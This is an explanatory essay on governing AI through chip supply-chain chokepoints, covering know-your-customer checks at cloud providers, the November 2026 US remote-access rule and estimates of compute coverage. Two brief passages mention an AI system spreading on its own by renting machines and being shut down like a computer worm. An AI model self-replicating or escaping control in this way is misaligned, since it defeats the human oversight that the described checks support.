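# Firms or states: who must take part in an AI regime built on supply-chain chokepoints

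## What is an AI regime built on supply-chain chokepoints, and who can join it?

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. A chokepoint is a stage of this supply chain that few firms control and that is hard to bypass. An AI regime built on chokepoints is a set of limits on AI development that those firms enforce by checking who wants the hardware and for what, and by turning away anyone who would break the limits. Governments already use the same chokepoints for a narrower purpose. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely to slow Chinese military uses of AI. Using chokepoints to hold back dangerous AI everywhere would be a much bigger undertaking, and it is an open question whether it would require the participation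 of a handful of companies, the governments that regulate them, or nearly every state in the world.

### Why act on the hardware

Some proposals aim to keep AI to tools and narrow systems, which handle one kind of task or act only under human direction, and to prevent general agents that plan and act on their own. A rule written in those terms is hard to enforce because whether a system counts as general is a matter of judgment, developers know far more about their systems than inspectors do, and outsiders may never learn that someone has copied a trained model to a private server. So these proposals usually regulate a system by how much compute went into it instead of by what it is. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems.

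*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no one can take them back after publication, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is in one place, and others can't use its capacity while one user is using it. Whoever holds the chip can cut off a user, by unplugging the network if necessary. Inspectors can count chips and read their performance off a specification sheet. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, though Sastry and colleagues allow that an operator might put one underground or inside another industrial site. Inspectors who find a data center still don't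 know what is running in it.

Compute is only a rough proxy for what a system can do. A cap on compute would restrict a very large protein-folding model as much as a general agent of the same size, and it would miss small specialized models with dangerous abilities. Sastry and colleagues list this second problem among the weak points of the approach. Algorithms also improve, so a fixed cap permits more capable systems every year. The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap, so someone needs the authority to change the rules after everyone has joined.

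### One chip, from lithography machine to renter

The chain starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars, so a rival cannot appear quickly. But according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Chinese manufacturers willing to absorb the extra cost can produce small amounts of near-frontier chips on older deep ultraviolet machines.

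TSMC, in Taiwan, buys and runs EUV machines. It is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so a customer it turned away would have few alternatives. Customers also have to wait for capacity at its factories. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders who plan to expand their compute consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck.

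Nvidia designs its chips, sends the finished layouts to TSMC to be made, and sells the chips under its own name. AMD works in much the same way. Google and Amazon also have their own AI chips (Broadcom does design work on Google's), but they put most of them in their own data centers. Those chips are never sold to an outside buyer, so there is no sale at which anyone could ask questions.

Next, a server maker such as Super Micro mounts the chips in servers and sells them, directly or through resellers. Each additional intermediary makes diversion easier. Diversion is the movement of a chip, or of its use, to an unauthorized party or place. According to a Russian trade-press report, *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), US prosecutors have accused people with ties to Super Micro of arranging to move about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China.

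The servers end up in a data center, and the company that owns the building does not always own the machines. A landlord may supply space, power and cooling to a cloud operator, which installs the servers and rents out their computing time, often to an AI developer that never handles the chips. Diversion can happen through rental too, without any hardware moving. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives a clear example, in which an advanced American chip sits legally in an overseas data center and a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents it.

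### What each company can see, and what it can refuse

A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding a good or service the wrongdoer needs. For example, aviation rules require airlines to verify passengers' identities and to deny boarding in certain cases (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Every company on the chip's route could in principle do something similar, but each knows different things and can withhold different things.

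| Company | Buyer | Chip design | Location | Workload | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker (ASML) | The factory that orders each machine | No | Where the machine stands | No | A sale, servicing, spare parts |
| Foundry (TSMC) | The company that places the order, which may be a front | The layout it manufactures | Not after the chip leaves | No | A production run |
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD) | Direct customers, often not the final user | Its own | Only where operators run tracking software | Very little | A sale, priority in supply, partner status |
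| Server maker or reseller | The next buyer | Which chips are in the server | The delivery address | No | A sale |
| Data-center landlord | The tenant | No | Yes | Power drawn, not what it is for | Space and power |
| Cloud operator | The account holder, and its owners if the operator checks | Which chips it runs | Yes | Type and amount of computation, not code or data | Access, at any time |

The companies that are hardest to replace know the least about how chips are used. ASML could stop a factory from expanding, but it cannot tell whether a chip from that factory will help train a shopping recommender or a general agent. A cloud operator can tell much more. Heim and colleagues judge that it could probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from large-scale inference (running a finished model for users) and estimate how much computation each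 used. But it could not check which model was involved or what data it was trained on without seeing the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing" techniques may one day let customers prove such facts without disclosing anything else, though that needs more research. For now, an operator can enforce a limit on computation fairly well but can hardly enforce a rule about narrow systems.

Suppliers also differ in how quickly their refusals take effect. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control its end use, while a cloud operator can shut off a renter at any moment. Refusals by a toolmaker or foundry are slower still, since they affect only chips that have not been made yet.

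Data center landlords can cut off customers, and one has already done so. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the owner of a Malaysian data center ended its contract with Megaspeed in April 2026 and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

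A cloud operator knows the name on an account but may not know who is behind it. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which come from banking, require a business to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. If a two-month-old company in Singapore asked to rent 5,000 chips, for example, the cloud operator would check its registration, trace its owners, ask what the chips are for, and refuse if its parent company was on a prohibited list.

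How much this checking achieves depends on coverage, the share of relevant compute that passes through a participant able to check its use and refuse it. Suppose the world has 100 equal clusters, and the operators of 70 have promised to enforce a limit. If 10 of those 70 are rented out through resellers and their operators never learn who the final customers are, coverage is 60 percent, because those operators cannot check how their clusters are used.

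### Four ways to take part

Firm-level participation means a company accepts and applies the limits itself, whether or not its government has joined an agreement. State-level participation means a government binds the firms and users in its jurisdiction, by its own law or under an international agreement. The two allow roughly four arrangements.

The lightest version is a set of voluntary commitments. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the large cloud companies would each promise to refuse customers who break the limit, and write that promise into their sales contracts and terms of service. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could enforce safety stipulations in their terms of service before any regulation requires it. This would be quick, and contracts can cover foreign customers without diplomacy. But a company can drop its promise. Egan and Heim make a related complaint that the voluntary safety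 standards seven leading US AI companies accepted in 2023 were unenforceable and unlikely to change how the rest of the industry behaved.

One state can instead pass a law that binds firms at home and, as far as its legal reach extends, abroad. The current example is a US rule on remote access from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP (total processing performance) is trillions of operations per second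 times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or nearly 16,000 TPP, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

The US government regulates several parts of the chip supply chain. Its rules impose duties on data center operators outside the United States as well as on hardware suppliers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes tighter conditions for foundries and chip packagers that handle work for designers without US approval.

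In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule limits who gets the compute, and an American developer can still rent as much as it can pay for. The Legal 500 notes that the rule excludes certain commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shop or social network shows each user, unless they contain generative models. BIS therefore already treats a narrow use of a chip slightly more leniently than a general one.

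A coalition of host states would include the governments with authority over chokepoint firms: the Netherlands for ASML, Taiwan for TSMC, the United States for Nvidia and the largest clouds, and probably Japan for other equipment and South Korea for memory chips. The closest example so far is the US-Dutch-Japanese deal on semiconductor export controls, which Egan and Heim cite alongside the American measures. Such a coalition needs only a few signatories and can do without China, but excluding China gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

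*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing China in through a treaty that it would lead jointly with the United States. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models exceed that ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This is very strict compared with the roughly 760 H100s in the American rule, though BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies can use, not the size of a cluster.

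Scher and colleagues want a treaty because they think a halt would fail if cautious actors were the only ones to stop. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

In practice, nearly every arrangement involves both firms and states. Even the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would track new chips through the concentrated supply chain, which would presumably mean relying on the records of companies like TSMC and Nvidia. Company measures also tend to have some connection to a government. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the BIS rule took effect, Nvidia imposed a new condition on neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud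 Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). They must run Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before a Senate committee on 3 December.

It is hard to say whether that counts as a voluntary commitment. Nvidia supplies the software and has leverage over neoclouds, which would have little to rent out without its chips. But the government provides the list of customers to keep out and carries out the audits. The BIS rule had also just required suppliers to ask foreign data centers who their customers are and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Nvidia would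 have had much less reason to ask where its chips were if BIS had not been involved, and its software provides much of what the auditors examine.

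## How much computing power would a few firms' commitments cover?

The value of a promise by Nvidia or a cloud company depends first on how much of the world's computing power that company supplies or runs. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that draws on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

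These numbers are uncertain. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026 that removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total. The shares below are for the end of 2025 unless otherwise noted.

### Concentration at each layer

TSMC's position in AI chips is nearly as strong as ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC makes the logic wafers, the silicon that does the calculating, for the four leading American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, these four account for about 97 percent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Huawei accounts for the other 3 percent. The chart leaves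 out smaller designers, so TSMC's true share is probably a little different.

TSMC also joins the logic chips to memory, a step known as advanced packaging. The four designers use 80 to 85 percent of its advanced packaging capacity, but they used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. TSMC could therefore ration AI chips at the packaging stage without restricting phone processors.

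Memory is also a chokepoint, although lists of firms for a coalition tend to omit its makers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it in large quantities. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market.

Among chip designers, Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the new computing power in the last quarter of 2025, Google 22 percent, and AMD and Amazon 5 percent each. Google used to keep its chips, called TPUs, in its own data centers. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026, so Nvidia is no longer the only big designer with outside customers to check.

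Ownership of finished chips is more spread out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Meta has no cloud business, so its share has to be subtracted to find what a coalition of cloud providers would cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes 11 to 13 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Meta. Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of all AI compute, so Meta's Nvidia chips come to about 8 percent of the world total, and its AMD chips bring that to perhaps 9 percent. The other four companies own about 62 percent.

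| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 7.4 million | 37% |
| Meta | 1.8 million | 9% |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies (legal purchases and Chinese-made chips) | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Chips smuggled to China | 0.66 million | 3% |
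| Everyone else | 2.7 million | 14% |

Epoch estimates the figures for Google, CoreWeave, xAI and smuggled chips directly. The others are calculated from its percentages, so they are rougher. "Everyone else" is mostly smaller neoclouds, government-backed projects in countries such as France and Singapore, and companies like Tesla.

Only the cloud companies could replace these estimates with exact counts, and they treat the numbers as highly confidential. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none was willing or able to say how many chips the providers had in each region.

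### Chips already installed and chips not yet made

The table shows the stock of compute that owners already have. Companies further up the chain mainly affect the flow, the chips that factories add each quarter. If TSMC stopped making a designer's chips, those already delivered would keep running, and the designer could keep selling from its inventory. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. A refusal by ASML to sell machines would take even longer to have an effect, because factories could keep using the ones they have. Nvidia has slightly more influence over the stock than TSMC or ASML, because its customers want the next generation of chips and may accept conditions on the current one to get it.

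But new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. There are some signs of a slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. Designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments kept growing at the same rate through 2026, they would total about 33 million that year, well above the 20 million installed before 2026.

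If every supplier had refused to sell to xAI from January 2026, its share of world compute would have fallen from about 3 percent to about 1 percent within a year. That would be a severe penalty for a company in a race, but it would do much less to prevent a dangerous training run, because xAI would still have its 550,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. TSMC and ASML can keep a company from building such a cluster only if they act years, or at least months, before it exists.

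### Three coalitions

Coverage is reach, the share of compute that participants run or supply, multiplied by accuracy, the share of forbidden uses that they would recognize and refuse. Reach can be estimated from the table, but accuracy is largely guesswork. Suppose the limit is a cap on the computation used to train any one system, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Coalition | Reach over installed compute | Assumed accuracy | Coverage | Range |
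|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | 62% | 80% | 50% | 31–56% |
| The four clouds and Nvidia | A further 29% | 25% for the addition | 57% | 34–79% |
| The four clouds, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Nothing further | None | 57% | 34–79% |

Nvidia's extra 29 percent consists of its chips at Meta, CoreWeave, xAI and "everyone else". The figure excludes Nvidia chips in China, whether bought legally or smuggled, on the assumption that Nvidia has no say over their use.

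The results depend on several assumptions:

- All AI compute counts equally, so a chip that ranks advertisements weighs as much as one that trains a general agent.
- The clouds get it right 80 percent of the time. They can probably recognize a large training run, but they will miss some customers who hide behind resellers and shell companies or split a run between providers. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems still to solve. The range runs from 50 to 90 percent.
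- Nvidia gets it right 25 percent of the time, with a range of 10 to 80. This is borrowed from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses those values for the share of chip smuggling that has come to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nvidia's new tracking software may do better at finding chips, but it isn't designed to judge what they compute.
- The clouds apply the limit to themselves as strictly as to their customers. This is a generous assumption for Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If Google exempted that laboratory, the first coalition's coverage would fall from 50 percent to about 43.
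- Customers who are refused don't move to another supplier.

The same method gives similar results for new chips. In the last quarter of 2025 the four clouds received about 56 percent of new compute, slightly less than their share of the stock, because Nvidia's sales were growing fastest among other customers. Commitments from the four clouds would cover about 45 percent of new chips, and adding Nvidia would raise that to about 55 percent.

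TSMC and ASML add nothing to the coverage figure, even for new chips, nearly all of which TSMC made, because neither company can tell how anyone will use a chip. They do protect against a participant leaving. If Nvidia abandoned its commitment, or a new designer without one tried to take its place, TSMC could refuse to make the chips. The coverage figure doesn't include this protection because it describes a single moment.

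It may also be wrong to count all compute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do much of the work at the frontier. These five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly 30 percent of the stock, according to Epoch's median estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their combined 2.9 million, mainly from the four clouds and CoreWeave. The clouds could cover as much as 74 percent of the five developers' compute if Google's own laboratory is included, but at most 48 percent if only checks by one company on another count.

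### What each coalition misses

Companies that own their clusters and use them for their own work are outside the first coalition, because they have no cloud provider to question them. Meta and xAI together hold about 12 percent of world compute. Tesla adds less than 1 percent, based on the 120,000 H100-equivalents it reported for September 2025. Companies move in and out of this group. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave.

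Neoclouds are a gap mainly because there are so many of them. CoreWeave holds 4 percent of world compute and has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, so its signature would matter. The smaller ones, at least dozens of them, own perhaps half or more of the 14 percent listed as "everyone else". Some of their capacity reaches customers through a participant, Microsoft, which rents machines from neoclouds and then rents them out to its own customers. Other capacity belongs to projects that national governments champion. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and they made up 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025. A company that enforced a private limit on one of them could end up in a dispute with a government.

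Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of the compute in Chinese hands. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch infers the rest from how much smuggling probably goes undetected and how many sellers work in China's gray market. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that such chips mostly end up in private clusters, since a public cloud that openly used them would risk its legitimate business with Nvidia.

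No company in the three coalitions can directly close the gap left by Chinese-made chips. Of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies hold legally, about 400,000 are Nvidia's. The other 700,000, or 3 to 4 percent of the world total, are probably mostly Huawei's. The AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's largest site. More recent Epoch estimates, based on customs records and Chinese production, suggest that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China. None of these figures include the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle, so a coalition of cloud companies could reach it.

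Openly released models are harder to measure because anyone can download them and run them on hardware that no participant has examined, but their lag behind the best closed models can be measured. The lag has been about four months on Epoch's general capability index since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A limit on training could stop such a model from being made, but once it is public, users can run it on another machine if a cloud refuses to host it.

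Whether gaps of this size are acceptable depends on how low the limit is. A run on about 400 H100s, working at a third of their rated speed, would reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10^24 operations, in three months. A seller in China's gray market told reporters about one order for 2,000 chips, five times as many as that run needs. The smuggled chips in Epoch's central estimate could do more than 1,600 such runs at once. With a limit this low, a coalition with 57 percent coverage, or even 95 percent, would do little to prevent them.

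With a ceiling a thousand times higher, the same run would need about 400,000 H100s. Outside the four clouds, only Meta, CoreWeave, xAI and possibly a pooled Chinese effort have that many. A handful of extra signatories might then cover nearly everyone who could break the rule. But the ceiling would have to come down as algorithms improve, so a coalition that was large enough when it formed would gradually become too small.

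### Hard to replace, or able to see

Companies closer to the user see more of what the chips are doing, but there are also more of them. Only one company makes EUV machines, while a developer can rent chips from four large clouds and dozens of neoclouds. OpenAI already rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so a customer that one cloud turned away might well have an account with another. It is less certain that the other cloud would have enough spare capacity.

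Upstream refusals are harder to get around, but they are imprecise. TSMC can refuse to supply Nvidia but can't refuse a particular training run, so a refusal would cut off hospitals and banks along with the offender. Four designers use most of TSMC's advanced packaging, so by refusing one of them it would also lose a customer that its packaging business depends on. The threat is more believable against a small, new designer than against any of the four.

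Upstream companies can do more by making their customers run checks. Nvidia's new tracking condition for neoclouds already does this for chip location. If Nvidia also required CoreWeave and "everyone else" to examine workloads, and they did it as well as the large clouds, accuracy over their 18 percent of compute would rise from 25 to 80 percent, and coverage would rise from 57 to about 67 percent. That is a bigger gain than Nvidia's own checks provide. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a young company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips has a strong reason to rent them all out. If the neoclouds managed only 50 percent accuracy, coverage would be about 61 percent.

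A condition of this kind would achieve little for Meta's clusters, or for the part of xAI's that xAI keeps for itself, because each company would be checking its own training runs.

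## How do know-your-customer duties work at a cloud provider?

The estimate that a few companies could cover 57 percent of the world's AI compute rests on a guess that the large clouds would catch 80 percent of forbidden uses. Whether they would catch that many depends on what they ask their customers, which answers they can confirm, and what they do when an answer looks wrong. The most detailed checks now in force come from the US rule on remote access to chips, which is meant to keep computing power from China. A regime against dangerous AI would refuse customers on different grounds, but cloud operators would have to collect nearly the same information.

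### One customer, step by step

Take again the two-month-old company in Singapore, and suppose that it asks an operator in Malaysia for 1,000 H100s for a year.

The operator first verifies the customer's identity. It gets the registration papers, confirms that the company exists, and checks that the person signing the contract is authorized to act for it. Egan and Heim think this step would also make it harder for an AI system trying to spread on its own to rent machines to run on, because providers would deal only with real legal entities.

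The operator next traces ownership upward until it reaches the customer's ultimate parent. If a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the Singapore company, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company, the customer counts as Chinese under the American rule. Below, "restricted companies" means companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a place the rule targets.

The operator then asks what the customer will do with the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's advice to the industry, recommends getting a written statement of these uses, including any model training. The operator also needs to know who the work is for, because the rule covers even a customer with no Chinese shareholders if it trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.

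Checking the size of a customer's rental is the easy part of the provider's duty. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. Katten advises operators to keep a running total for each group of related customers, so that three sister companies renting 300 chips each are counted as one customer with 900.

The operator also looks for warning signs. Katten mentions a large cluster reserved for one customer, a reseller or broker that hides its clients, and an affiliate under Chinese control. BIS had already published a list of warning signs specific to data centers and rented infrastructure in May 2025, when it dropped an earlier chip rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Singapore company's age is another warning sign, since few two-month-old businesses need $30 million worth of chips.

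The operator can then refuse the customer, ask BIS for a license, or sign the contract. If it signs, Katten recommends clauses that forbid resale and use by restricted companies, and that let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the account. These clauses matter because the customer's answers can go out of date, for example if the customer is sold or takes on a client in Shenzhen. An operator that finds out can cut the customer off the same day.

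The compute is the only item in this customer's file that the operator has measured. The rest came from the customer or from company registers, which hold whatever the owners chose to file.

### Where the idea came from

When Egan and Heim made their proposal in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to impose one on providers whose customers use very large amounts of compute. They would define "very large" by the total number of operations a customer runs, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days come to 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10^24 operations if the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed.

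Above the threshold, a provider would gather information on the customer, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme with its own technical staff and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Egan and Heim argued against an outright ban on Chinese customers using American clouds, because it would cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own capacity. Renting out chips also lets a provider see how much of them a customer uses.

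Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 by describing four roles for compute providers, which they define as anyone who makes large amounts of compute available, including a company that supplies its own AI laboratory. They think a developer shouldn't be able to escape the checks by calling its usage internal, which matters a great deal for Google and Meta.

| Role | What the provider does | What the US rule of November 2026 requires |
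|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and facilities against theft and attack | Apparently nothing |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and how much compute they use | Customer checks that a chip seller can pass on to BIS |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their activity follows the rules | Checks on identity and ownership, but very little on the work itself |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | No access above the threshold for restricted companies without a license |

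Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities separately from record-keeping, since a provider can keep good records for years without sending them to anyone. Their examples of what a provider could do as an enforcer go as far as refusing to host an unlicensed model or shutting down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI that would have made part of this law. American cloud companies would have had to run an identification program for foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duty to domestic customers, because an American developer can build a dangerous system too. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the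 proposal appears to have stalled. But the proposal also relied on a 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which the revocation left in place, so Commerce could in principle revive the proposal.

### The American rule on foreign data centers

BIS long held that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows it considerably. The section still controls chip shipments, but whether a shipment needs a license now depends on who will use the chips remotely.

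The duty falls first on the company that sells or ships the chips. It needs a license if it knows that the data center will exceed the threshold. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this diligence as two layers deep. The seller has to obtain the checks the data center ran on its own customers, make sure they cover direct and indirect ownership, and be able to give them to BIS. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

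If an operator starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies after the chips are installed, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a license. This holds even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and WilmerHale finds no exception for the foreign data centers of American companies. According to Jones Day, sellers that ship without a license must tell buyers about this condition.

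In practice, the two duties put very different amounts of pressure on an operator. An operator that wants to buy next year's chips has to collect customer information now, because its supplier will ask for it. If an operator already has all the chips it wants, no supplier will ask. Renting them to a restricted company above the threshold would still be illegal, but BIS would have to find out some other way.

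The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 more in Indonesia. If the two sites work as one pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license. If they run separately, each has 6.3 million and the operator doesn't need one. Under this definition, common ownership alone doesn't seem to make sites linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest.

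It is also unclear whose use counts toward the total. WilmerHale adds up the access of all the restricted companies at a site, while Katten refers to a single company. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s in one building, they would exceed the threshold on WilmerHale's reading but be far below it on Katten's. Companies can raise such questions with BIS until the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

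BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centers that were already serving restricted companies until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that don't get one face future export restrictions. Many of the contracts that prompted the rule are therefore presumably still running in early December 2026. BIS reviews applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that the transition clause covers data centers providing "significant" computing power without defining the word, though BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

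The largest gap is that the text, as National Law Review reads it, covers only foreign data centers, since chips installed in the United States have not been exported. Under this section, a restricted company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia might therefore be able to rent them in Virginia without one. The stalled 2024 proposal was aimed at American providers, and the government would at least have learned from it who their foreign customers were.

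BIS also uses customer checks inside China. A US rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the recipient screens its own remote users and keeps out unauthorized ones. These checks depend on a Chinese company's willingness to carry them out.

### What 12 million TPP buys

Dividing 12 million TPP by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second. By National Law Review's count, a customer passes the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's large GB200 racks. The servers for 758 H100s draw roughly a megawatt. BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, so a customer just under the new threshold could occupy a small part of a data center that was itself below the older guidance's 10-megawatt mark.

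No training run reaches its chips' rated speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s do about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or 2.3 × 10^24 over 90 days. The table shows how long runs of various sizes would take.

| Size of training run | Why the size matters | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | The ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose | 39 days |
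| 4 × 10^24 | Their estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 5 months |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act presumes that a model this large poses systemic risk | 13 months |
| 10^26 | The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 10.6 years |

These times could fall by up to half for a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek has done, because TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

The threshold therefore works reasonably well against a company that wants to reach the frontier with one operator. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, more than 40 times the number that requires a license. The threshold does much less to stop smaller models. A restricted company can stay below it, rent chips for five months and train something the size of DeepSeek-R1 without anyone needing permission. Running or adapting a published model takes even fewer chips. DeepSeek-R1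 runs on a couple of eight-chip servers.

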